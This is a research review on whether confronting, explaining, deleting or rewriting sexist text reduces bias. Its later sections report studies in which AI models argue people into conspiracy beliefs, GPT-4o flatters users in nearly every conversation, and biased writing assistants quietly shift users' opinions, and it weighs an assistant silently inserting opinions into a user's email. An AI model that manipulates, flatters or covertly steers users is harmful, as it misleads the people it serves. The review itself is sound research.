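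In 2018, Laura Parker and colleagues proposed showing people evidence of their own bias as a remedy. In four studies, they gave participants computerised feedback on decisions they had just made. Confronted participants felt worse about themselves, which helped explain why they showed less bias or intended to monitor themselves more closely. For Mark, such feedback might show that he called four of the six women he appraised last year "emotional" and none of the men. He could no longer answer that he would have written the same about a man. However, the assistant would need access to his old appraisals, and he might dislike learning that it had been counting the words he used.

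A later experiment on showing people evidence of bias had less encouraging results. In *Overcoming the threat of anti-bias interventions*, 101 participants, most of them women, rated university teachers and then saw evidence of gender bias in such ratings. For some of them, the evidence supposedly included their own ratings. These participants were no more inclined to watch for bias in themselves than those who saw evidence only about other people's ratings. Whether the instructions emphasised promoting fairness or preventing bias also made no difference. Since everyone saw some evidence of bias, the experiment tested only the added effect of being told that their own ratings showed it too, which is narrower than the effect Parker and colleagues studied. With only about 50 people on each side of the comparison, it could also have missed a modest effect.

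Stereotypes that seem flattering are even harder to confront successfully. In *How to Confront a Compliment?*, Burns confronted some participants over negative stereotypes of women and others over positive ones. Those confronted over negative stereotypes felt guiltier and showed less bias than people who weren't confronted, but those confronted over positive stereotypes did neither. An assistant would therefore probably have more success challenging "too emotional to lead" than the version of Mark's email in which he says he would hate to see Priya put through so much stress.

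In 2021, Burns and Granz varied whether the critic described a gender stereotype as negative or positive, and told participants that such stereotypes can create inequality. They also measured whether people accepted the criticism, which most experiments had not done. Participants who brooded more over the criticism tended to show less bias afterwards. This fits the idea that people have to take a criticism seriously before it changes them, but it isn't a direct test, because people who were already less biased may have been more willing to brood.

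Confronting a man about sexism does not always damage the relationship. In a 2011 experiment by Robyn Mallett and Dana Wagner, men worked with a woman who secretly belonged to the research team. She either accused them of sexism or disagreed with them about something unrelated to gender. The men she accused of sexism tried harder to make up for it, and they and the woman ended up liking each other more. These men were also better at spotting sexist language later. Wood and colleagues excluded that last result from their review because the men had been told to look for sexist language, and a man who can find it when asked may still use it. But the result is relevant to the distinction between nudges and boosts, because a boost is meant to build the skill of spotting the problem, even if the men showed that skill only when asked.

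The participants in all these experiments were mostly willing to cooperate. Kroeper points out in *Expecting Prejudice Confrontation to Backfire* that earlier experiments all took place where norms of equality were strong, such as American universities. Some highly prejudiced participants still used fewer stereotypes after a confrontation, but the people around them would have disapproved if they had not. In a 2007 dissertation on sexism that Wood and colleagues describe, for highly prejudiced people, confrontation worked best when they also learned that others opposed sexism. Members of a misogynistic forum instead see others endorse sexism every day.

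Kroeper's task is unusually close to Mark's situation. Participants wrote a story about a day in the life of someone from another group and then revised it, some after a critic had said that their stereotypes were bothersome. Kroeper counted how many stereotypes they removed. Most other experiments gave people a new test instead of having them revise a draft. An assistant needs to do well on both kinds of task, because Mark has this email to fix and others to write next month.

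### A week later

Only six of the studies that Wood and colleagues pooled waited before measuring bias, too few to analyse how quickly the effect fades. Chaney and Diana Sanchez published one of the better-known delayed studies in 2018. White participants whom an experimenter had confronted over negative stereotypes of Black people still used fewer such stereotypes a week later. The effect was very large, about one standard deviation. The confronted participants also felt more guilt, dwelt more on what had happened and became more motivated to treat people equally.

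The effect was about half as large in a follow-up by Chaney, Sanchez and colleagues, *The Breadth of Confrontations as a Prejudice Reduction Strategy*. White students did the photograph task aloud. The experimenter told some of them that a few of their answers "seemed a little offensive", that the man behind bars could be a bartender, and that people shouldn't use stereotypes. A week later, 193 students did a similar task online. On the trials with Black men that were designed to invite stereotyped answers, the confronted students gave such answers 21% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. They also used fewer negative stereotypes of Latinos (24% against 37%), which the experimenter had never mentioned.

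In a second study, with 161 participants, criticising stereotypes about Black people also reduced stereotyping of women. About 20 minutes after the confrontation, participants gave stereotypical answers, such as "nurse" rather than "doctor" for a woman who works at a hospital, on 56% of trials, compared with 69% in the control group. Stereotypes of Asian Americans as clever were equally common in both groups, at over 90%, so people had not become careful about every group. They may not have thought of "smart student" as a stereotype, much as Mark may not see a problem with wanting to protect Priya.

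The results gave less support to the theory that confrontation reduces stereotyping by making people feel guilty. Confronted students felt only about 0.4 points guiltier on a seven-point scale, and guilt did not account for the drop in stereotyping a week later. In the second study, guilt helped explain only the drop in positive stereotypes about Black people.

In the third study, Chaney and colleagues recruited 151 White men online. When some of them used stereotypes about women's roles, what appeared to be another participant objected. One to three days later, in what looked like an unrelated study, the confronted men used fewer negative stereotypes of Black and Latino people than the control group. They had also become more motivated to treat people equally regardless of race, which partly explained the difference.

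The researchers excluded 30 men who thought the conversation was fake, and 24 of the 30 were in the confrontation group. Twenty of those had objected that the other person was accusing them of something they hadn't said. After further dropouts, 84 men remained, of whom 36 had been confronted. Leaving out the men who objected is understandable, since a scripted critic will sometimes respond to something that wasn't said, but these are exactly the men who would reject a criticism as invalid. Losing the annoyed people makes the treatment look better, as it does when platform users quit after a removal. An AI system will also accuse some people of things they didn't say, and it won't be able to exclude them.

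The effects on thinking may last longer than a week. In *From confronted to confronter?* (2025), White participants again used fewer stereotypes one week after being confronted, and after a month they were still more likely to report dwelling on their biases. They also said more often that they would object to prejudice in an imagined situation, but they were no more likely to report having objected in real life. The longest follow-up in Wood and colleagues' review, Munger's Twitter experiment, found no effect after two months.

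### Teaching people about sexism in general

A confrontation responds to something a person has just said. In other experiments, researchers teach people about sexism without waiting for them to say something sexist, so they can test explanations without accusing anyone.

Julia Becker and Janet Swim reported three such experiments from Germany and the United States in *Seeing the Unseen* (2011). They asked some participants to keep a diary for a week of the sexism they came across. Women who did this endorsed sexist beliefs less afterwards, but men did not. Men's beliefs changed only when the exercise also led them to feel empathy with the women involved. This counts against the theory that men like Mark merely lack information, because seeing the incidents was not enough to change men's beliefs. The second half of a good explanation, which tells Mark what Priya stands to lose, may matter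 more for him than the first.

A year later, the same researchers told some people how common benevolent sexism is and others how it harms women. Learning about the harm made people endorse benevolent sexism less, but learning only that it is common was not enough. This suggests that explaining the harm may also help with the stereotypes that Burns found so hard to confront. If an assistant says only "this is a common stereotype about women" about Mark's protective email, it leaves out the information most likely to persuade him and tells him that many people agree with him.

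The way people receive information matters too. The Workshop Activity for Gender Equity Simulation (WAGES) is a board game about academic careers. Two teams move their pieces towards promotion, and one keeps suffering small setbacks like those women often face. Each setback seems too minor to complain about, but together they leave the team far behind. Matthew Zawadzki, Stephanie Shields and colleagues (2014) compared students who played the game with students who received the same information without playing, and found that the players endorsed sexist beliefs less afterwards. The researchers thought this was partly because players discover the unfairness for themselves, which provokes less reactance. A comment on an email can't do all this, but the blank in Mark's suggested rewrite uses the same idea.

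Carter, Onyeador and Lewis (2020), in *Developing & delivering effective anti-bias training*, report that diversity training costs organisations nearly $8 billion a year. They recommend that training raise both awareness of bias and concern about it, and give people strategies for changing their behaviour. The hour-long bias training described earlier, which Edward Chang and colleagues tested on 3,016 employees in 2019, met much of this description but changed attitudes more than behaviour. Groups that had been less supportive of women improved their attitudes but didn't change their behaviour, while groups that already strongly supported women changed their behaviour somewhat. Explanations of misogynistic text may likewise help most with people who already support women.

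Teaching can also backfire. In the 2011 work on self-determination and prejudice discussed earlier, Lisa Legault, Jennifer Gutsell and Michael Inzlicht gave participants one of two brochures against racial prejudice. The controlling brochure urged readers to comply with social norms against prejudice, while the other encouraged them to find their own reasons for valuing equality. Compared with people who had read neither, readers of the controlling brochure then expressed more prejudice and readers of the other brochure expressed less. A second experiment, which prompted the two kinds of motivation more subtly, had similar results.

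This seems to conflict with Czopp and colleagues' finding that hostile confrontations annoyed people but still reduced stereotyping. Perhaps the results differ because Czopp's participants had just done something specific that they could recognise as a mistake, while readers of the brochure were told off for nothing in particular. The measures also differed. Legault and colleagues looked mainly at reported and automatic attitudes, and pressure may work less well on these than on stereotyped answers. Either way, "You must not describe women as emotional" seems needlessly risky when the message could just as easily leave the choice to Mark.

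Feedback can also go wrong by judging the person. In one experiment in *Effects of Promotion and Compunction Interventions on Real Intergroup Interactions*, all participants took the same test of attitudes to mental illness. The researchers then told some that they were highly prejudiced and others that they were not. Every participant then met somebody who apparently had a history of schizophrenia. The researchers concluded that a high level of guilt harmed the encounter. Unlike Parker's evidence or the bartender example, their feedback judged the whole person and gave no particular sentence to fix.

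### Feedback in education

None of the confrontation experiments separates a notice, a correction and an explanation. Research on education does. A computer that marks a pupil's answer can say only that it is wrong, give the right answer, or explain why that answer is right. Fabienne van der Kleij, Remco Feskens and Theo Eggen (2015) pooled 40 studies of computer-based feedback and compared these options:

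| Feedback to the learner | Average effect on learning | Nearest response to misogynistic text |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right or wrong | 0.05 | Notice |
| The right answer | 0.32 | Rewrite that the writer can see and compare |
| An explanation or other elaboration | 0.49 | Explanation, often with a correction |

Pupils learned almost nothing from being told only that an answer was wrong. They learned most from explanations, whose advantage was greatest on harder tasks that required pupils to apply what they had learned. This is encouraging because Mark will probably never write the same sentence about Priya again, so he would have to recognise the problem in a different sentence about somebody else.

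*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (2020), by Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and John Hattie, covers 435 studies of all kinds of feedback and reports similar results. Feedback rich in information had an average effect of 0.99, compared with 0.46 for plain correction and 0.24 for rewards and punishments, the category that probably includes blocking a post.

The analogy with a pupil who has made a mistake holds best for a writer who wants to be fair and doesn't see what his sentence implies. A pupil usually wants the right answer and accepts that the teacher knows it, but Mark may think that he is right and the assistant is wrong. Being corrected for sexism can also feel like an attack on one's character, which being corrected in long division does not. Wisniewski and colleagues found that feedback does more for knowledge and physical skills than for motivation and behaviour, and a hostile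 writer lacks motivation. A silent rewrite is also weaker than the middle row of the table suggests, because a pupil who sees the right answer at least knows that hers was wrong, whereas Mark may assume that the assistant only improved his style.

I would expect the ranking to carry over to well-meaning writers, though with smaller gaps, and not to hostile ones.

### Small studies and brief treatments

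*Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2021) raises the most serious doubts about this literature. It reviews 418 experiments on reducing prejudice, published or completed between 2007 and 2019. It leaves out prejudice against women, so it provides no direct evidence on whether explaining sexism works, but the methods it criticises are largely the same as those used in experiments on sexism.

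The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations. Paluck and colleagues translate such figures into a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. An average effect would move someone who started at a slightly cool 40 towards Black people to about 48. But the effect shrank steadily as studies got larger, from 0.61 in studies with at most 25 people in the treatment group to 0.19 in those with 78 or more. An effect of 0.19 would move the same person only to 44.

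If the treatments worked equally well everywhere, large and small studies should find similar effects on average. But a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, and journals prefer significant results, so small studies that found little often go unpublished. Larger laboratory studies tended to find smaller effects, and when Paluck and colleagues extended this trend to a hypothetical, extremely large study, the predicted effect was close to zero. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because small studies sometimes use more intensive treatments and the larger real studies still found some effect. Even so, the trend is strong enough to give reason to doubt the average effect.

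About three quarters of the experiments in Paluck and colleagues' review tested "light touch" interventions, which are cheap, easy and usually take less than ten minutes. A comment on a draft is lighter than most of these. The review groups confrontation with other methods that appeal to people's values and self-image. This category had an average effect of 0.41, but only 0.06 on what people intended to do, and all 35 of its experiments took place in a laboratory or online. The average in the five largest was 0.29, but this estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Diversity training had a smaller average effect, at 0.30 across six experiments and 0.07 in the two largest, one of which was Chang and colleagues' trial.

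Wood and colleagues looked for the same problem in their own review and found only limited evidence of it. They had sought out unpublished work, which supplied 36 of the 91 results. Its average effect was 0.43, compared with 0.62 for published work, but this gap could be due to chance. More precise studies tended to find smaller effects, but some large positive results seemed to be missing as well as small ones, and publication bias would not explain the missing large ones. Study quality is also a concern, because Wood and colleagues rated none of the results as having a low risk of bias. Results with a high risk had an average effect of 0.64, compared with 0.40 for the rest.

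The participants were also very similar. The typical sample had a median age of 19 and was 97% White, and all but one came from the United States. Researchers with links to Monteith's laboratory produced 63 of the 91 results. Their skill at running these experiments is useful for testing a theory, but it leaves open how well a moderator or a chatbot would do.

By a rough calculation, future trials would need much larger groups than past studies had. The median confrontation study had 87 participants, or a little over 40 in each group. In Paluck and colleagues' data, studies with the largest treatment groups found roughly half the effect of studies with groups of that size. If the effect of confrontation shrank as much, it would be about 0.27 instead of 0.54, and a trial would need about 215 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If only half of that smaller effect came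 from the reasons and the rest from being challenged at all, a trial comparing explanations with notices would need about 860 people in each group.

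## Controlled experiments on deletion, AI dialogue and AI rewriting

The confrontation experiments compared criticism with silence, so they don't show whether a moderator should delete a comment or answer it. Other researchers have built mock forums, chats and writing tools in which they randomly assigned deletion, argument or rephrasing. They mostly recruited ordinary people online, usually for pay, and none looked for people who had posted misogyny. Many participants were only onlookers, which limits what we can infer about someone like Mark.

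### Deleting hostile comments or answering them

Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018), in *Normative change and culture of hate*, came closest to comparing deletion with criticism directly. They paid 180 people in Germany three euros each to write in an online forum. Each participant saw nine pictures about feminism, gay and transgender rights, refugees or poverty, each with a thread of earlier comments, and had to add a comment to each. Only the earlier comments differed between groups.

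| Condition | Earlier comments in each thread | Change in average hostility | People who wrote something very hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile comments stay | 2 friendly, 2 neutral, 2 hostile | (baseline) | 11 of 47 |
| Hostile comments gone | 2 friendly, 2 neutral | −0.39 | 3 of 46 |
| Friendly comments only | 3 friendly | −0.40 | 8 of 42 |
| Hostile comments with rebukes | 1 friendly, 1 neutral, 2 hostile, 2 rebukes | −0.14 | 11 of 45 |

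Three raters scored each comment's hostility from 1 to 9 without knowing which group it came from. The last column counts people who wrote at least one comment with an average score of 7 or more.

Deleting the hostile comments lowered average hostility, and far fewer participants then wrote something very hostile. Rebukes lowered the average only slightly, and chance could explain the difference. Chance could also explain the 0.25-point gap between deletion and rebukes, so the averages don't prove that deletion worked better. The number of people who wrote very hostile comments is better evidence that it did, with 3 after deletion and 11 after rebukes. On the three threads about feminism, deletion lowered hostility by 0.33 points and rebukes by 0.10, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

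Removing the neutral comments as well brought no further benefit. Eight people in that group still wrote something very hostile. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter suggest that a uniformly friendly forum may have provoked reactance or left people unsure what the norm was. With so few people involved, the result may also be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't show that blocking works better than explaining. Nobody deleted or criticised the participants' own comments, so it shows only how onlookers behave after seeing how others were treated. People in the deletion groups didn't know that anything was missing, and may simply have copied the politer tone they saw. The rebukes hardly explained anything. "This is a prejudiced judgment" names the prejudice without saying what the comment implies or whom it hurts, which makes it more like a public notice than an explanation.

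The rebukes were also at a disadvantage because the hostile comments stayed visible above them. Readers could see that some people disapproved of hostility but that others were hostile. In Cialdini and colleagues' terms, the injunctive norm conflicted with the descriptive norm. Deletion left no such conflict. The forum was also static, so participants had no reason to fear a rebuke themselves. They spent about ten minutes there, and the researchers did not follow up with them.

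### How moderation affects the people who read sexist posts

Sasse and Grossklags (2023), in *Breaking the Silence*, varied deletion and criticism separately, much as in the two-by-two table in the first section. They recruited 839 German speakers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them £2.25 each. Participants imagined joining a Facebook group for their home town. In the group, a student looking for a room had received a suggestive chat-up line, and a mother looking for a nanny had been told that she was uncaring and should stay at home.

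For some participants the moderator had deleted both replies, and for others the replies were still there. The moderator had also either said nothing, contacted the men privately, or criticised them in public. In the public criticism, the moderator said that the comment was degrading and broke the group's rules, and urged its author to read the rules. This counts as an explanation, though it is brief and much of it is reprimand.

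When the sexist replies stayed up, criticism made a large difference. Participants felt safer in the group by 0.83 standard deviations if the moderator had criticised the replies publicly, and by 0.53 if the moderator had contacted the men privately. They were also more willing to take part. But when the moderator had deleted the replies, criticism added nothing to either. In the invented figures in the first section, the explanation also helped only when the text went out. But this experiment measured how readers felt, and a man whose comment has just been deleted might react quite differently.

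Explanations did help readers see a deletion as fair. Participants rated deletion with public criticism as fairer than deletion alone, by about half a standard deviation among women and nearly 0.9 among men. They rated moderators as fairest when the criticised comment stayed visible. Sasse and Grossklags suggest that this is because people want to judge the offence for themselves.

Public criticism of a deleted comment also made sexism seem more common in the group than deletion without comment did, by 0.86 standard deviations, presumably because readers learned from it what they had missed. A moderator who explains every deletion in public may therefore persuade people both that the rule is fair and that many members break it. Explaining privately to the writer would avoid the second effect. The private condition didn't test whether such an explanation would also change the writer, because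 participants read only that the moderator had been in touch with the writer.

Women felt less safe than men when the sexist replies stayed up, but deletion and criticism helped both. Whether sexist comments keep people out of discussions is less certain. A preregistered experiment, *Do Sexist Comments Hinder Participation in Online Political Discussions?*, found no effect on willingness to join in, although both men and women became more afraid of sanctions.

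Explanations might also encourage other readers to step in. *Tackling hate speech online* (Jia and Schumann, 2025) tested this with 246 people in the UK, also recruited through Prolific. Participants read a racist tweet about Chinese people, either alone or with one of four kinds of reply, which tried to educate the offender, called on people to intervene, changed the subject or abused him. The researchers expected the educational reply to make readers more willing to report the tweet, reason with its author and comfort the victim. Overall, the replies had no effect on what people said they would do, although changing the subject made readers more inclined to ignore the tweet. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from explaining, and it recorded intentions a few minutes after people had read the thread.

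### AI that argues with people's reasons

The rebukes in these forums were the same whatever the reader believed, but people can give an AI system their reasons and get a response to those reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this with Americans who believed in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three exchanges, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

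Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The original paper reported a difference from the control group of 16.8 points in one experiment and 12.3 in the other. Belief fell by about six points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. The participants were paid members of commercial survey panels. They held beliefs that most people would call false, but they hadn't broken any rule and weren't being punished.

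*Science* later published a warning about the paper, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, because the researchers had applied their criteria for including people inconsistently. The researchers said that a reanalysis upheld their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 include 2,044 believers in the main analyses, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract. The drop is still about 20% and still lasts for two months, so the mistake affects the exact figures more than the conclusion.

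Researchers later investigated why the conversations work. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the dialogue on 1,297 people and found the effect in most of them. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations also worked when participants thought the AI was human. This fits the finding from the confrontation experiments that criticism from a computer works about as well as criticism from a person.

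*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) compared arguing against a claim with simply calling it incorrect, which is the comparison that matters most for explanations. The participants were 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. In some groups, an AI checked each person's own claim and argued against it. Other participants had an unrelated conversation or read a simple statement that their claim was incorrect. The tailored dialogues reduced people's confidence in their claims more than either alternative. Also tailoring the argument to people's values made no clear difference.

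The plain statement is much like a notice, since it gives a verdict without a reason. The dialogue beat it, which is the best evidence from AI experiments that reasons add something to being told that you are wrong. But the experiment didn't test reasons alone, because a conversation also takes longer and lets people object. A two-line explanation might do no better than the plain statement. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. A five-turn dialogue did better, by 0.38 standard deviations, than a comparison group whose members either chatted about something else or read a fixed fact sheet. Facts that don't address a reader's own reasons may therefore be less useful, although only some of the comparison group had read the facts.

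Evidence can't settle Mark's sentence as neatly as it can a conspiracy theory. If the assistant cites research on how well women lead, he can answer that he was only talking about Priya. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes the closest study of prejudice, which was supported by the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Conversations with an AI chatbot reduced participants' belief in these theories and led them to view Jews more favourably. In the introduction, ADL attributes the effect of the earlier conspiracy dialogues mainly to their factual content. The change in how people felt about a group is encouraging, because confronting people about stereotypes did almost nothing to change their general beliefs. But much misogyny, unlike an antisemitic conspiracy theory, makes no claims that can be checked.

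AI can argue just as effectively for false beliefs as against them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models moved average belief substantially in both directions, and people found the AI more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

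In the same experiments, participants wrote mock social media posts after the conversation. These posts improved a great deal when the AI had argued against the conspiracy theory, but changed little when it had argued for it. So an explanation can change what people write as well as their attitudes, at least immediately afterwards and when nothing is at stake. The conspiracy experiments show that AI can argue well enough to change minds, but their participants had agreed to the conversation, and someone whose message has just been blocked may not sit through one.

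### AI conversations about feminism

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran the AI experiment closest to the subject of misogyny. They recruited 616 people in the UK through Prolific and asked them whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then had a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough. In others, they told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far, and in the rest they gave it no position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

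Compared with the control group, people who heard that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that view. People who heard that it had gone too far moved 0.38 points the other way. When the model had no assigned position, it still moved people 0.37 points in the feminist direction. The pro-feminist conversations had the most effect on people who disagreed with them at the start. Each further point towards "too far" in a person's initial opinion added about a quarter of a point to the shift.

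This is evidence against the idea that people who dislike feminism will refuse to change their minds when a machine argues with them. However, "feminism has gone too far" is a political opinion that people can hold without being hostile to women, and nobody accused the participants of sexism. They also answered only one question, right after the conversation, when some may have wanted to give the respectable answer. The experiment can't show whether they would have treated a female colleague differently.

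The transcripts suggest why the feminist side did better. When GPT-4o argued that side, it introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations and addressed people's reasons in 85%. When it argued the anti-feminist side, it hedged and changed the subject more often, and if people objected to that position, it addressed their reasons in only about a quarter of conversations. This fits the conspiracy studies, in which the AI also answered people's own evidence, but the researchers did not randomly assign these ways of arguing. Frantzi and colleagues point out that good arguments for the anti-feminist side may just be scarcer.

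GPT-4o flattered and accommodated people in nearly every conversation. This had no detectable connection with whether they changed their minds, though people treated this way felt more persuaded. Participants also rated both sides as about equally persuasive, even though one side changed their views more than the other. A developer who chose explanations by asking users which ones convinced them could therefore favour flattering and accommodating explanations over ones that change minds.

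### Short replies to stereotypes

An assistant that comments on a draft will usually have only two sentences to make its point. Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written replies of about this length in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*. They paid more than 1,200 people in the United States $2.50 each to read ten short exchanges in the style of social media. In three of the four groups, five of the exchanges began with a stereotype about women. One stereotype was that women are emotionally unstable, which is nearly the same as Mark's claim.

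One group saw neutral replies to the stereotypes. Another saw replies saying that anybody can have the trait, for example that people of all genders can be emotionally unstable. A third saw facts that supposedly contradicted the stereotype. The control group saw ten exchanges about subjects such as hiking and pets. Although the researchers didn't present it this way, the control group's feed resembles what readers would see if a moderator had removed every stereotype without telling them.

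Afterwards, participants took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words. Someone who links women with family should sort more slowly when female names share a key with career words than when they share one with family words. Participants also answered five direct questions about gender. Overall, the replies did little to reduce bias on either measure. Some groups, such as older men, showed less implicit bias after some of the replies, while younger participants, especially young women, showed more. Such patterns often appear by chance when researchers divide a sample by age, gender and treatment, so these results are too weak a basis for designing different explanations for young women.

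In an earlier study, people rated both kinds of reply as potentially effective, and the factual ones more so. Kiritchenko and colleagues conclude that these judgements don't predict whether a reply reduces bias. This matters because a good deal of research on AI-written counterspeech has only asked people which explanations they like, which is much easier than testing what the explanations do.

The test may have measured something too different from what the replies taught, though. A reply about driving or assertiveness gives people little reason to sort "office" and "wedding" differently. The large effects in the confrontation experiments came from tests that closely matched the criticism. The replies also weren't very good. The researchers did not check the AI's facts, and its claim that men and women don't differ in emotional stability is doubtful, since women tend to score somewhat higher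 than men on neuroticism questionnaires. A reader who knew this could dismiss the reply. It would be safer and more relevant to tell Mark that an average difference on a questionnaire is very weak evidence of whether Priya can lead a team.

These participants were also reading stereotypes written by other people and had no text of their own to revise, so the experiment doesn't cover an assistant commenting on a sentence just before its author sends it.

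### AI that rephrases and co-writes

A rewrite gives no argument, but it could still influence the person who sends it. The first informative experiment on this used rewrites that people could see. For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle and colleagues paired up people who disagreed about gun control and had them chat online. In some pairs, one person had an AI assistant that occasionally offered more considerate versions of a message before it was sent. These might restate the other person's point, acknowledge it or be more polite. The writer could send one, edit it or keep the original.

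In online chats about gun policy, people accepted about two thirds of the rephrasings a tool suggested. The conversations went better, and participants became more willing to respect people on the other side. Their opinions on gun policy didn't move, as the researchers intended when they designed the suggestions to leave each person's position alone. The 1,574 participants came from an online sample and had strong opinions but no record of abuse, and the main results come from a survey after the chat. Participants saw each suggestion next to their own words, so the experiment didn't test silent rewriting. It suggests that many people will accept a better phrasing from a tool without being lectured first.

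The outcome is different when an assistant changes what people argue. As the first section described, Jakesch and colleagues found that writers' opinions moved towards the side their assistant favoured. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same effect with biased autocomplete, and warnings didn't prevent it. They also had some participants read similar suggestions as ordinary text, which moved opinions less than writing with the assistant did, so new arguments alone don't explain the shift. Having the words appear in their own writing seems to have made a difference.

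Most of those participants didn't notice the bias. They were paid volunteers who wrote on set topics and hadn't done anything wrong. The researchers asked for their opinions soon after they finished writing, so it is unclear whether the shifts lasted until the next day or the next time they wrote something.

A silent rewrite would involve Mark less than these assistants involved their users, because he would sign the new email without composing it and might not read it closely. None of the experiments covered here gave people a finished rewrite of their own prejudiced message and then measured what they believed.

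The content of the rewrite probably matters more than whether Mark notices it. The silent version from the first section doesn't include the claim that women can lead as well as men, so even if Mark comes to believe what he has signed, it gives him no reason to change his view of women. He might become more confident that Tom is the better choice, because his case now reads like a considered judgement. The effect that makes biased writing assistants worrying would then work against Priya.

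An assistant could write something more favourable to her, such as that her colleagues respond well to her energy, and Mark might come to believe it. But the assistant would be putting an opinion he doesn't hold, and perhaps a false claim, in his email without giving him a reason he could weigh or reject. The experiments on autocomplete suggest that telling him afterwards might not undo the effect.

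## Randomised trials on social platforms

Some researchers have studied people who were already using Nextdoor, Twitter or Reddit, rather than paid volunteers, often just after those people had written something offensive. They randomly varied how the platform or another user responded, then counted what people posted over the next few weeks. The responses ranged from saying nothing to offering a long conversation with a chatbot, but no trial compared these two.

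None of the trials studied misogyny separately. The researchers mostly used lists of slurs or software that scores comments for rudeness to find offensive text, so the results apply best to explicit hostility. Most of these systems would probably not have flagged Mark's email to Dan.

### Hiding offensive posts

In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, David Grüning and Matthew Katsaros report two trials on Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. Nextdoor hid offensive text from half the users and showed the other half everything. In the 2022 trial, it hid a comment only after another member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would want to remove it. Many people had already read the comment by then, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%.

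In the trial that began in November 2023, Nextdoor used Perspective to score posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them. Perspective is a Google tool that rates how likely a text is to be rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments fell by about 70%.

Even this much stronger filter didn't change how people behaved. Those who saw less offensive text visited as often as the others, read and wrote about as much, and produced about as much offensive text. The only other difference was that the comments they saw were slightly less toxic on average. This is reassuring for platforms worried about losing traffic.

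The trials tested whether people become more civil when they see less hostility, so they don't show that correcting people silently fails to improve their behaviour. Nextdoor randomised what people read and not what happened to their own posts. If someone in the filtered group wrote an offensive comment, users in the other group could still see it. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter tested a similar effect in a mock forum, where deleting hostile comments made newcomers friendlier.

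The results may differ because the mock forum had proportionally more hostility to remove. A third of its earlier comments were hostile before the researchers took them out, whereas the average user in the 2022 Nextdoor trial had seen about two offensive comments in the previous month, among hundreds of other posts and comments. Removing those two hardly changes what the neighbours seem to approve of.

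The trials also included all kinds of users, and very few were offenders. In the month after the 2022 trial began, participants wrote about one offensive comment for every 80 people. With so few offensive comments, even 100,000 users are too few for a precise estimate. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that neither trial could have ruled out a fall of a quarter in the number of offensive comments.

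Grüning and Katsaros suspect that the filter failed to change behaviour because nobody knew about it. They cite an observational study of Facebook, covered in the next section, in which removing comments and notifying the commenters reduced later violations, but hiding comments without a notice did not. Their suspicion is reasonable, but neither Nextdoor trial tested it by including a group that received a notice.

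### Asking people to reconsider

Twitter tested something close to a notice. When a user was about to send a reply that Twitter's software classified as offensive, a prompt displayed the draft and asked whether the user wanted to review it first. The user could edit the reply, delete it or send it unchanged. The prompt contained no explanation of what was wrong with the reply or whom it might hurt.

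*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week trial with 219,052 users, half of whom received these prompts. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time. Before the trial, they asked outside annotators to check 1,929 replies that would have triggered a prompt, and the annotators agreed that 95% were toxic.

Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, deleted 9% and revised 22%. Of 100 revisions the researchers examined, 37 were less offensive than the original, 3 were more offensive and 60 were just as offensive. In 23 cases the user had changed nothing of substance, and in 18 the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Overall, about 17% of the prompts led users to delete a reply or make it less offensive.

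Over the six weeks, users who received prompts sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.2. They sent just as many replies overall, so the prompts didn't simply drive them away. Other users also responded to them slightly less offensively. The change would be noticeable across a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but the typical offender behaved almost as before.

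Users in the prompted group were 4.3% less likely to draft at least two replies that met the criteria for a prompt, and 12.9% less likely to draft at least five. (The paper's discussion gives 20% for the second figure, but its counts, 8,232 users against 9,450, give 12.9%.) This measure includes what people typed before any new prompt could stop them, so prompted users had changed how they wrote.

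Part of that change may have been evasion, because people who learn to mask offensive words with asterisks from the start will trigger fewer prompts without becoming less hostile. Some users found a way round Twitter's prompt even though it gave them very little information about why their tweet was flagged.

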